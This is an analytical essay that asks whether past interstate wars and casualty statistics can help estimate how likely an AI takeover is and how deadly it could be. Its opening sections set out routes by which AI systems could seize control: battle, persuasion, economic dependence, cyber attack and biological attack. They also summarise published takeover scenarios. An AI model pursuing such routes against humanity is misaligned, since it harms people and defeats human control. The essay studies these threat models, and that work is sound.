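# Wars between states as evidence about conflict between AI systems and humanity

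## What does it mean to judge AI takeover by past wars?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. It has never happened, so people who want to judge how likely it is look for similar events in history, often wars between states. Scholars have recorded the participants, deaths and outcomes of two centuries of these wars, and war is the most familiar example of two parties fighting over who gets to decide. People draw opposite lessons from this record. Some conclude that a very clever opponent would still lose to a side with more people, factories and weapons. Others notice how often the smaller side has won, and conclude that a clever opponent would be dangerous even if it started with very little.

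### AI takeover, and the kind of opponent it involves

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control, which is different from human extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and in several of them a government, a company or a small group of people intends the killing. Such an event would be a takeover only if AI systems ended up in charge. AI systems could also take over without killing anyone, leaving people comfortable but unable to change any important decision.

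Whether an AI system would try to take over depends partly on how capable it is. According to AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, a weak system with its own aims might simply obey, one with roughly human power might strike deals, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. The article counts any trait that helps in making effective decisions as intelligence. This is broader than everyday usage, and in war it includes a general's sense of timing and an envoy's charm.

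AI systems in late 2026 are strong and improving quickly, but unevenly. In December 2026, the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. A month earlier, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still controlled the process.

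AI models' judgment lags behind their other abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, covers abilities relevant to AI research, which are also becoming harder to measure. METR had earlier found that the length of task a leading model could complete, measured by how long a human needs for it, doubled every four months. The new tests added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and that the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

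Planning a campaign against an opponent is more like those open-ended tasks than like coding, where a computer can check the answer. There is little direct evidence of how well AI systems handle strategy. Researchers who put chatbots in charge of simulated international crises found that the models could reason about what their opponents were thinking, understood game theory, and often escalated. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the researchers had not used the top-tier versions. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists "failure of strategic imagination" among five ways language models go wrong in open-ended wargames.

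Arguments about takeover mostly concern later and stronger systems than these, and whether military history is useful depends on how much stronger they are. The philosopher Simon Goldstein limits the analysis in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because models of strategic conflict are no use when the gap in power is vast, just as a person who steps on an ant-hill is not fighting a war with the ants. Past wars could therefore be informative only about AI systems in a middle range, which are able to threaten states but must still take into account how states might respond.

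### What counts as a war between states

An interstate war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of recognised states, conventionally with at least 1,000 battle deaths in total across all the states involved. The convention comes from the Correlates of War Project, which J. David Singer and Melvin Small began and whose lists start in 1816. Under the project's rules, which Sarkees sets out in *The COW Typology of War*, regular armed forces must fight on both sides. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 people or commits 1,000 armed personnel to active combat.

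The Correlates of War Project also defines states strictly. For the years before 1920, for example, its *State System Membership* requires a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions. AI systems have no citizens or diplomats, so the project could not count a fight between them and a government as an interstate war, however many soldiers died. The fight would belong in another of the project's categories, such as wars between a state and an outside group or wars within a state. Goldstein thinks a war within a state is quite possible, since AI systems might be incorporated into existing countries and rebel there, and points out that civil wars account for most wars and most war casualties today. Goldstein defines war much more loosely than the project does, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal.

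The word "sustained" adds a less obvious restriction. Singer and Small wanted to separate war from one-sided killing, so they left out massacres of disarmed people and long operations in which troops die of disease without any combat. Their measure of severity covers only military personnel. These rules are reasonable for studying armies, but under them an engineered epidemic that killed half of humanity could add no battle deaths to their count.

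### Five routes to control

A route here means the main way AI systems would gain control, and there are five to consider. In battle, AI systems would use drones, robots or other weapons to defeat human armed forces. By persuasion, they would get people, including officials and officers, to hand over power or use it on the systems' behalf. Through economic dependence, they would come to run so much of production and administration that overruling them would do people too much harm. In a cyber attack, they would break into the computers that control weapons, electricity, money or communications, and seize or disable them. In a biological attack, they would release a pathogen, or threaten to, and take control from people too sick or frightened to resist.

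Of the ways AI could take over, only battle looks like a war between states. Cyber and biological attacks are still hostile acts, and a state might use either alongside its army. Persuasion and economic dependence need not look like conflict at all. They may have no clear start, and the losing side may welcome each step.

The routes can also combine. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company launches a covert cyber attack on its own government, which responds with military force. Fighting spreads to other companies, and one of them sends out drones carrying lethal pathogens but keeps a vaccine to bargain with. In another scenario, nobody plans the outcome. Robots become the main producers, consumers and voters, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. Some humans turn to violence near the end and immediately lose. Someone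 might have predicted that defeat from military history, but by then humans had already lost their economic and political power without any military force being used to take it.

### Three uses of war data

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred within the class. For example, a bank deciding whether to lend to a new restaurant might look up what share of restaurants closed within five years of opening.

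Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker side won 30 of the 100 wars on a list, a base rate of 30 per cent. Someone who treats a conflict between AI systems and humanity as another such war, with the AI systems as the weaker side, would start by giving the AI systems a 30 per cent chance of winning, then adjust for the specifics of the conflict. A list of civil wars or colonial conquests might give a different figure, and there is no formula for choosing the right list. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

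People also use war data to estimate an effect size, in this case how much better strategy improves a side's chances when resources stay the same. Researchers estimate it by comparing sides that had similar resources but used them differently. Military scholars use the term "force employment" for how a side uses its forces, including doctrine, tactics and command, as distinct from how large or well equipped those forces are.

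People also study past wars to learn the mechanisms by which clever plans fail. The enemy adapts, supplies run out, or the defeated population refuses to obey. Frequencies matter much less for this purpose, because a single well-documented campaign can show how a plan failed.

Arguments about AI often run these uses together, yet any one of them can carry over to a new kind of conflict while the others do not:

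- A mechanism can carry over alone. An AI system attacking power grids would face engineers who learn and repair, much as an army faces an enemy who digs in. This would be true even if the share of wars that weaker states win had no bearing on computer intrusions.
- An effect size can carry over alone. If AI systems commanded drones in one conventional battle, studies of what good tactics add might apply to that battle, though the wider campaign rested on persuasion and fitted no list of wars.
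- Even a base rate can carry over alone. Weak parties that choose their own moment may wait for good odds in any sort of contest, and so succeed about equally often, whether the usual cause of failure is a broken supply line or a software patch.

Effect sizes from past wars are also limited because every commander was human, so they can measure only the gap between good human commanders and poor ones. A future AI system might be better than the best general by more than that gap, and a system with the poor judgment that METR found in its tests might be worse than the poor human commanders.

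### Two opposed inferences

The reassuring inference from past wars is that resources and chance decide them, so intelligence gives only a limited edge. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist who studies war, argues for something close to this in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Weisiger reasons that competent enemies avoid being predictable, and that even a perfect intelligence will often lose to an unpredictable enemy. Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended on a brilliant deception, but if the French and British generals had seen through it sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. A superior mind might have found the best available gamble, but it would still have been gambling. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* reaches a similar conclusion from strategy games, where numbers and position matter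 more as the game grows more complex.

Weisiger's argument is almost entirely about mechanisms, which is a strength because the argument does not depend on AI takeover belonging to any class of wars. But it is about a country that acquires advanced AI and uses it against other countries. Weisiger does not take the extra step of applying it to AI systems that act against humanity. Weisiger also thinks cyber operations are where AI could most plausibly outperform humans significantly, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless.

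The argument for alarm is that materially weaker sides win often enough for skill to be dangerous. Its best-known version uses conquests rather than wars between modern states. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo recounts how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within roughly two years brought down an empire of several million, mostly by recruiting its enemies. Kokotajlo attributes this to the Spaniards' somewhat better technology and somewhat greater strategic and diplomatic cunning. If so, an AI system would need only a comparable advantage over its opponents, not miraculous weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. A later essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, goes further, arguing that whoever first gains a decisive cognitive and strategic edge can make formal checks and balances irrelevant in practice.

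Kokotajlo, who disclaims any expertise as a historian, uses the past in all three ways. He makes a claim about a base rate when he observes that the conquistadors had few failed attempts compared with their successes. He tries to estimate an effect size with a thought experiment in which 500 local warriors receive Cortés's equipment and training and probably still fail to conquer Mexico. This holds the technology fixed to isolate what the leadership added. He also describes mechanisms, such as alliances and hostage-taking. Critics have objected that smallpox explains much of the conquistadors' success, which would weaken the effect size estimate far more than the account of mechanisms.

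Both inferences can start from the same base rate. In the invented list, the weaker side won 30 of 100 wars. A cleverer weak side should still expect to win about 30 times in 100 if those victories came from luck, but more often, perhaps much more often, if they came from skill. Choosing between the inferences requires an estimate of how much skill adds, which the base rate doesn't provide. Someone could accept the reassuring inference in full and still be alarmed, because even a 30 percent chance is high when the stake is lasting control over humanity's future.

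Both inferences also assume that the AI systems would be the weaker side. Scholars use the term "material preponderance" for having more troops, weapons, population or output than the opponent. Humans would presumably have it at the start of an open revolt. After years of growing economic dependence on AI systems they might not, and then the rule that resources decide wars would favour the AI systems.

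## What do data on past wars show about who wins?

The side with more resources usually wins a war between states, but researchers disagree about how often. Some find that standard measures of strength predict the winner no better than a coin toss, while others find that a good measure predicts the winner in about four wars out of five. They disagree mostly because they select conflicts and measure strength differently. These choices can put the share of wars won by the weaker side anywhere from a fifth to about a half, and both the reassuring and the alarming inferences about AI takeover start from that share.

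### How researchers list wars

The Correlates of War list, which most researchers use, has 95 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007. Correlates of War's *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023) counts a conflict as a war only if 1,000 battle deaths occur within twelve months. Earlier versions of the data added up deaths over the whole war, according to *HCD codebook v1*, the guide to a separate conflict dataset, so a long war of small engagements could have met the earlier threshold but not the current one. Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816* dates a war between two states from their first battle to their last, whatever their governments declare.

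The threshold for counting as a participant in a war is so low that it includes countries that made only token contributions. Colombia and Ethiopia each sent roughly a battalion to the Korean War, so they are listed as participants alongside the United States and China. A count of how often strong participants win therefore includes many countries that had little effect on the result.

Coders decide who won and who lost from historical accounts, not by a numerical threshold. They can also record a compromise, a stalemate or a war that turned into another kind of conflict. In 2016, the political scientists Stam, Reiter and Horowitz rechecked all 95 wars using the project's own criteria. More than 30 per cent of the wars needed a revision to at least one basic entry: whether the war happened, who took part, who started it or who won.

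Their corrected version, the Interstate War Data, also breaks large coalition wars into smaller ones. Germany beat Poland in 1939 and France in 1940, then lost to the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States in 1945. If the Second World War is counted as one war, Germany lost to a richer coalition, but if it is counted as several, Germany won some of them, including one against an opponent of comparable strength. The number of wars on a list and how often the stronger side wins therefore depend partly on how researchers divide them.

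Both lists leave out many conflicts. They omit the American Civil War because the Confederacy was not a recognised state, and Britain's 1879 war with the Zulu kingdom for much the same reason. They also omit surrenders without a fight, such as Czechoslovakia's to Germany in March 1939, which was one of the most complete defeats of a weak state. Governments choose which quarrels to fight over, so the wars on the lists are not a random sample of contests between the strong and the weak.

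### The standard index of national resources

To say which side was stronger, researchers most often use the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It covers military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. For each of these, the Correlates of War Project works out a state's share of the world total in a given year. The state's score is the average of its six shares:

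CINC = (personnel share + spending share + steel share + energy share + population share + urban population share) ÷ 6

The score runs from 0 to 1. To compare two opponents, researchers divide one side's score by the sum of both scores to get a capability ratio.

Take two invented states. Northland is large and mostly agricultural, and Southland is small and industrial.

| Share of world total | Northland | Southland |
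|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 6% | 2% |
| Military spending | 2% | 4% |
| Iron and steel | 1% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 2% | 3% |
| Total population | 12% | 1% |
| Urban population | 7% | 1% |
| **CINC score** | **0.050** | **0.025** |

Northland's capability ratio is 0.050 ÷ (0.050 + 0.025), or about 0.67, and Southland's is about 0.33. By this measure Northland is twice as strong, although Southland spends twice as much on its forces and makes four times as much steel. Northland scores higher because it has many more people, and two of the six components count people directly.

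Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which extends the index to 2022, warns that the quality of the underlying data varies greatly between states and years. A typing error in one earlier version gave Russia about 15 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million, which alone raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) warns that missing values and measurement error in military spending data threaten existing findings, and offers a new dataset that pools many sources to estimate the missing values.

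Better data would not settle how to weight the components. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, argues that any single score for national power involves arbitrary choices, because there is no common unit for adding steel to soldiers. This problem would be worse for AI systems. If they controlled half of the world's steel and energy but had no population, soldiers or military budget, they would score 0.17 against humanity's 0.83. These scores do not measure how long people could manage without the steel and energy, so the AI systems' low score would not show that their position was hopeless.

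### Tests of the standard measures

One can test a measure of military capability, such as army size, economic output or an index score, by counting how often the side that scored higher won its war. *Military Power* (2004), by the military scholar Stephen Biddle, is the best-known attack on such measures. It concludes that the standard ones are "no better than coin flips" at predicting real military outcomes. If so, a great deal of research on arms races, alliances and deterrence relies on poor measures.

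*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) similarly found that the capability ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. These disputes are a much larger and milder class of conflicts, involving the "threat, display, or use of force" between states, in the definition quoted by *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025). They can therefore end before anyone fires a shot.

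They then used the same data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which estimates each side's chance of winning if two particular states have a dispute. They entered the six components separately into a set of machine-learning algorithms, rather than averaging them, then fitted the algorithms to the outcomes of past disputes and combined the results. The score predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio does.

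Both measures use the same data, so much of the fault must lie in the averaging. Steel, for example, mattered more to military strength in 1900 than in 2000, but it always makes up a sixth of a CINC score. But the improvement is easy to overestimate. If the capability ratio removed 1 per cent of the error in a blind guess, a score that removed ten times as much would still leave 90 per cent of it.

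The choice of measure also affects other research. Carroll and Kenkel replaced the standard score with their own in 18 earlier analyses, and the fit usually improved. They also replicated a 2008 study of when states come into conflict and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Net resources and weapons

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual indexes mismeasure power because they count gross resources. A big, poor country may have a large economy and army, but it uses most of its output to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley calls what remains net resources and approximates it by multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per person.

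Suppose Northland has 120 million people and a GDP of $120 billion, while Southland has 10 million people and a GDP of $100 billion. Output per person is $1,000 in Northland and $10,000 in Southland. Northland has the larger economy, but Southland is the favourite on Beckley's formula, with about eight times the net resources.

Beckley's historical cases include the Opium Wars. When war with Britain began in 1839, China had the world's largest population and economy, and an army of several hundred thousand. Britain never had more than roughly 20,000 troops there, but by 1842 it had forced China to cede Hong Kong and pay an indemnity. Britain won a second war, with French help, in 1860. Neither war is on the Correlates of War interstate list, because the project counts China as a member of the state system only from 1860.

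Net resources partly explain Britain's victory over China. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1850 China produced about four times as much as Britain in total but only about a quarter as much per person, so Beckley's formula puts the two countries almost level. This fits the outcome much better than total GDP, which would make China the overwhelming favourite, but it does not explain how easily Britain won. Steam-powered gunboats and better artillery explain more of that, and GDP reflects these only to the extent that richer countries tend to have them.

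The formula also magnifies errors in economic statistics. Kitchen recounts that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 because statisticians updated how they calculated it. GDP enters Beckley's formula twice, so the same revision would have multiplied Nigeria's net resources by about 3.6, even though its army had not grown.

*Material military power* (Souva 2023) measures states' military power from 1865 to 2019 by their weapons, combining major naval, air and land weapons with nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. This measure correctly predicts the winner of about 80 per cent of bilateral wars, compared with 75 per cent for military spending and 69 per cent for net resources. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the weapons measure closes about 60 per cent of the gap between chance and perfect prediction, and net resources close 38 per cent.

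These differences depend on a small number of wars. The Correlates of War list has only 95 wars, not all of them bilateral, so the gap of 11 percentage points between weapons and net resources amounts to at most about ten wars, and recoding a few of them could change the ranking. Weapons are also a less pure measure of resources than GDP, because they partly reflect strategy. If a government made the good strategic decision to buy the right ships ten years before a war, Souva's measure counts the result as material strength.

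Two other studies support the view that resources matter a good deal. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory, and found that relative military capability was the most powerful and consistent. The advantage it found for democracies was much more fragile, because it depended on whether Israel was counted as Western.

*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) models disputes as a process in which states bargain and, if bargaining fails, decide how much effort to put into fighting. It uses the record of disputes to estimate each country's force multiplier, meaning how effectively the country turns raw capabilities into military power. It finds that the multiplier depends mainly on demographic and economic characteristics, and less on the type of government. If that is right, some of what looks like military skill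 is a product of wealth and population.

### How armies use what they have

Biddle thinks scholars' predictions of who wins were about as accurate as coin flips because scholars had been measuring the wrong thing. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts how he sorted theories of victory by whether they stress numbers, technology, or force employment, which is the way an army uses its troops and weapons. He argues that force employment has become increasingly important since 1900 because modern weapons can destroy almost anything that moves in the open.

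Armies that survive such firepower use what Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and advance in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves to the rear. This takes long training, and many armies never master it. Better weapons add little against an army that has mastered the system but are devastating against one that has not, so Biddle holds that the same new technology can have opposite effects in different wars.

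One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in July 1944. The British had over a thousand tanks and support from a huge air bombardment. The German defenders had far fewer weapons of almost every kind, but had placed them in depth, and the British tanks ran ahead of their own infantry and artillery. The attack stalled after about seven miles. Goodwood is good evidence that force employment can cancel a large material advantage in a single battle, but weaker evidence about wars, since the Germans lost Normandy within weeks and the whole war within a year.

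The soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy estimated from records of Second World War engagements that, man for man, German ground troops inflicted casualties on British and American troops at a rate about 50 per cent higher than they suffered them. Critics objected to his choice of engagements. Even if the estimate is right, the advantage would make up for only a small shortage of troops. Under Lanchester's square law, a classic model of combat, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. A force whose soldiers are 1.5 times as effective can therefore match an enemy with only about 1.22 times as many soldiers, because 1.22 squared is about 1.5.

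Armies also differ in how willing their soldiers are to fight. The political scientist Jason Lyall studied this in *Divided Armies* (2020), using 252 conventional wars since 1800, including many fought by African and Asian powers that the Correlates of War Project does not count as states. Lyall gives each ethnic group in a country a value of 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it represses them violently. The country's inequality score is the average of these values, weighted by each group's share of the population. A state that discriminates against 30 per cent of its people and violently represses another 10 per cent would score 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

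Lyall found that the armies of more unequal states performed worse. More of their soldiers deserted or changed sides, they lost more troops for each enemy they killed, and their commanders more often posted units behind the front to stop soldiers from fleeing. CINC scores don't reflect any of this, since they count a reluctant conscript the same as a volunteer. But an army that performs badly can still win. The Soviet Union used units to stop its own troops from fleeing in the Second World War, and it won despite enormous losses.

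### Why the results seem to clash

The measure is close to useless in one test and right 80 per cent of the time in another because the two tests evaluate it on different questions.

Most militarised disputes end with no winner. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 80 end in stalemate, the stronger side wins 12 and the weaker side wins 8. A forecaster who always predicted stalemate would be right 80 times. Knowing which side was stronger would hardly improve that record, even though the stronger side won 60 per cent of the disputes that had a winner. Resources such as steel output also matter less in a dispute, for example over fishing rights, because the two governments use so few of them.

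The treatment of draws can move the figures for wars by almost as much. Suppose the stronger side won 55 of 100 wars and the weaker side won 20, and 25 were draws:

- A researcher who drops the draws will report that the stronger side won 73 per cent of the time.
- One who counts each draw as half a win will report 68 per cent.
- One who counts draws as failed predictions will report 55 per cent, which is close to a coin flip.

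Gross and net measures of power point to the same likely winner for most pairs of countries. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, says that the common measures of power all correlate strongly with each other, and predicts that switching between them will therefore seldom change a study's results much. Gross and net measures disagree about large, poor states, such as China in the nineteenth century. Gross measures will look bad on a list with many wars involving such states, while all the measures will look alike if the list has none.

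Even so, small changes in a study's design can affect its results. In an example from the same chapter, a comparison of the two states within each pair found that the stronger one was more likely to start a conflict, while a comparison across pairs found that unequal pairs had fewer conflicts. Each result seems to support a different theory of war, though both could be true if unequal pairs rarely fight and the stronger state starts most of the fights they do have.

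How often the weaker side wins depends on how weakness is measured. It won about 20 per cent of bilateral wars if weakness means having fewer weapons, 31 per cent if it means having fewer net resources, and around half on Biddle's reading of the gross measures. Anyone applying the record to AI systems would have to say which kind of weakness the systems would have, because a system with stolen money and no weapons is weak in a different way from one that commands a few thousand drones.

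### Wars that resources fail to predict

If weapons predict the winner of 80 per cent of wars, strategy is only one of many things that contribute to the wrong predictions in the other 20 per cent.

Some failures come from errors in the data. If a researcher has the wrong troop numbers or codes the wrong side as the winner, a war can look like an upset even though the stronger side won. The revisions by Stam and colleagues suggest that this is a real possibility for many wars on the list.

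Alliances also make the winner of a war harder to predict. Military Strategy Magazine reports an analysis of 492 major battles in 62 interstate wars between 1900 and 2003, in which forces from different countries that fought side by side won almost 54 per cent of their engagements, a modest record for combined armies. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* finds that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because partners can leave the hard fighting to each other. A forecaster who adds up the members' resources will therefore sometimes pick the wrong side.

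One side may also care more about the outcome than the other. Kitchen points out that few people would say the United States was weaker than North Vietnam in the 1960s, though it failed to achieve its goals. North Vietnam's leaders were fighting to unify their country and accepted losses that American voters would not accept for a distant ally. Kitchen recommends thinking of power as a chance of prevailing, so a single defeat does not show that the loser was weaker. Morale, which Lyall's work bears on, can also affect the outcome, and so can luck. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, American dive-bombers running short of fuel found the Japanese aircraft carriers by following a lone destroyer.

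Even if the data were perfect and allies, stakes and morale never mattered, the share of wars whose outcomes weapons don't predict would not show how much strategy matters. Imagine 100 wars in which the commanders are all equally good, and weather and accidents give the worse-armed side a 20 per cent chance of winning each war. That side will win about 20 of them, and strategy will have decided none. Now imagine 100 wars in which the better commander always wins, and 80 of the better commanders happen to lead the better-armed side. Weapons again predict 80 per cent of the outcomes, but strategy has decided every war.

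Strategy can also matter a lot without explaining any differences in outcome. Every finalist in an Olympic sprint has trained for years, so training may explain little about who wins, but a spectator who joined the race would finish far behind. Similarly, most wars have competent professionals on both sides, whose efforts partly offset each other.

A better way to study skill is to estimate it directly. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* proposes inferring each state's ability from who beat whom, much as chess ratings do for players. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a state's chance of winning is its own ability divided by the sum of both sides' abilities. A state with an ability of 3 would beat a state with an ability of 1 in three conflicts out of four. Researchers could then check how much of a state's ability its resources explain. The remainder would still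 combine generalship, geography, morale and anything else that persists from one conflict to the next. Most states have also fought too few wars for a precise estimate.

It is also unclear how much of the unpredicted share anyone could ever predict. In *Limits to prediction*, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) ask whether limits to prediction in general will disappear as datasets and computing power grow, or whether some are permanent. For war, the answer affects how much an AI system could gain from superior intelligence. If upsets mostly come from facts that the losing side could have discovered, such as low morale in its own army or an enemy's secret ally, then a system that was better at gathering and interpreting information could avoid many of them, and could choose to fight when its opponents were about to suffer one. If upsets mostly come from chance, the system would have little advantage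 in predicting them.

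## Do the death tolls of past wars limit how destructive a conflict could be?

Past wars do not set a firm limit on how destructive a conflict could be. The deadliest, the Second World War, killed about 3 per cent of humanity, so any estimate of the chance of a war that kills everyone has to extrapolate far beyond the wars on record. Some writers put that chance at around 1 per cent by 2100, while others, using much the same records, put it at practically zero. A related argument is that centuries of new weapons have not made war steadily deadlier, so AI should not upset the balance between attackers and defenders either.

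### The size distribution of wars

The median interstate war on the Correlates of War list killed about 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed about 16.6 million. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, argued in the mid-twentieth century that war sizes follow a power law. In a power law, the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x raised to a negative power:

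Pr(x) ∝ x^−α, for every x above some minimum

The smaller α is, the more often very large wars occur. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested Richardson's claim on the 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A power law with an α of 1.53 fitted the 51 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths.

To find the chance that a war reaches at least a given size, one adds up the probabilities of all the sizes from there upwards, which lowers the exponent by one. For a war that has passed the threshold:

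chance of at least x battle deaths = (x ÷ 7,061)^−0.53

A war with twice the battle deaths of the Second World War would have about 33.3 million, or 4,712 times the threshold of about 7,000. Since 4,712^0.53 is about 88, about 1 in 88 wars above the threshold should be at least that deadly. Only 51 of the 95 wars passed the threshold, so the chance that a war of unknown size would be that deadly is about 1 in 165.

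On this formula, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. Few quantities in everyday life behave like this. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who had met a few hundred of these people would have little idea how tall the tallest was, and researchers with 95 wars to study have a similar problem estimating how large a war could be.

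The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to the same kind of data in *Only the Dead* (2019). His results imply that a given war has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching twice the toll of the Second World War, and about a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, roughly everyone alive. With Clauset's exponent and threshold, the chance of eight billion deaths is almost the same, about 1 in 3,000. If a new war starts every two years, Braumoeller's odds imply an 18 per cent chance over 80 years of a war at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 1.2 per cent chance of one that kills eight billion people.

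These figures are sensitive to small errors. Clauset gives α as 1.53 plus or minus 0.07. With the threshold held fixed, the chance of eight billion deaths varies from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 8,000 across that range. The figures also include only battle deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough to kill everyone, and the chance of that happening would rise to about 1 in 2,100.

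### Whether wars stop growing

A power law would be a poor guide if wars tended to subside once they reached a certain size. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, looked for this tendency in annual battle deaths between 1946 and 2008. They found that large wars mostly became large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each further year of a conflict, the fighting had about a 10 per cent chance of becoming roughly twice as deadly, and a 1 per cent chance of becoming ten times as deadly. Decreases of the same size were about equally likely.

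Civil wars tended to subside once they were killing more than about 500 people a year. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, but they had data on only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 of those wars. They suggest that civil wars subside because rebels cannot raise taxes and conscript soldiers as a state can, and because a civil war has only one country's population to draw on.

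Neither of those limits would clearly apply to a revolt by AI systems inside one country. The systems would not have to recruit people to grow, and they could run on computers in many countries at once.

A war between states cannot kill more people than exist. Its death toll would probably stop rising well before that, because armies have little reason to seek out farmers in the Australian outback, and a war that had already killed most soldiers and factory workers would be hard to keep going. Data on past wars cannot show at what death toll these limits would take effect, because no war has come close to it.

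### Grilo's far lower estimate

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, argues that the history of war implies a far smaller risk of extinction. The analysis uses combatant deaths per year as a share of world population from 1816 to 2014. Grilo chose annual figures, reasoning that a war could kill eight billion people over a century without ending humanity if enough children were born meanwhile. In the worst year, 0.15 per cent of humanity died as combatants. Adding an equal number of civilian deaths brings the total to 0.3 per cent, so extinction would be more than 300 times worse than the worst year in the data.

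Grilo then fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years, took the 100 that fitted best and worked out the chance of extinction that each implied. The middle value was about 1 in 16 trillion per year. Other ways of using the same curves give very different answers:

| Method | Annual chance that war causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Power law alone | about 1 in 8,200 |
| Average of the 100 best-fitting curves | about 1 in 760 |
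| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | about 1 in 16 trillion |

Almost all of these curves fit the observed years extremely well and diverge only for years worse than any on record. Statisticians often recommend one of them, a flexible curve related to the power law, for rare extremes. It has an upper limit below extinction, so it gives extinction a chance of exactly zero. The choice of curve and the method of combining the curves change the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of billions, and the data offer little basis for either choice.

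Critics objected to Grilo's use of the median. Suppose that nine curves imply no risk and a tenth implies a risk of 1 in 1,000. The median is zero, but someone who thinks each curve equally likely to be right should put the risk at the average, 1 in 10,000. Grilo replied that an average lets one extreme curve dominate the result, and that curves with implausible implications deserve less weight. That is a fair reason to trust the power law less, but not to ignore it. Even a 1 per cent chance that the power law is right would put the annual risk at about 1 in 820,000, which is small but some 19 million times Grilo's figure.

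Another critic pointed out that the same method, applied to two centuries of deaths from asteroids, would make an impact that killed a billion people look almost impossible. Astronomers estimate that risk by counting asteroids and calculating their orbits, rather than from past deaths. Grilo answered that the war data come much closer to extinction than the asteroid data do. That is true, but reaching extinction from the war data still requires a large extrapolation, by a factor of more than 300.

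Grilo more usefully checks what the power law requires. For the annual risk to be as high as the power law implies, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would need about a 15 per cent chance of going on to kill everyone. Grilo thinks this is far too high. The actual chance depends on the two sides' weapons and their reasons for fighting, which a curve fitted to past deaths does not include.

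### Whether the distribution has changed

All of these estimates treat future wars as draws from the same distribution as past ones. Clauset defends this assumption for the last two centuries. In Clauset's data, there were 19 large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003, but a period at least as quiet occurred in 62 per cent of simulations that assumed no underlying change. The quiet would have to last about another century to be statistically significant. In a University of Oslo blog post, a statistician reanalysed the same data and reached partly different conclusions.

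In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful because it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They used Lyall's broader list instead. Wars on that list began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000.

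For the largest wars, though, Spagat and colleagues found the evidence ambiguous, because there have been too few of them to show anything but a dramatic change. Wars have probably become rarer, which lowers the chance of an enormous one, but nobody has shown that the maximum possible death toll of a war has fallen.

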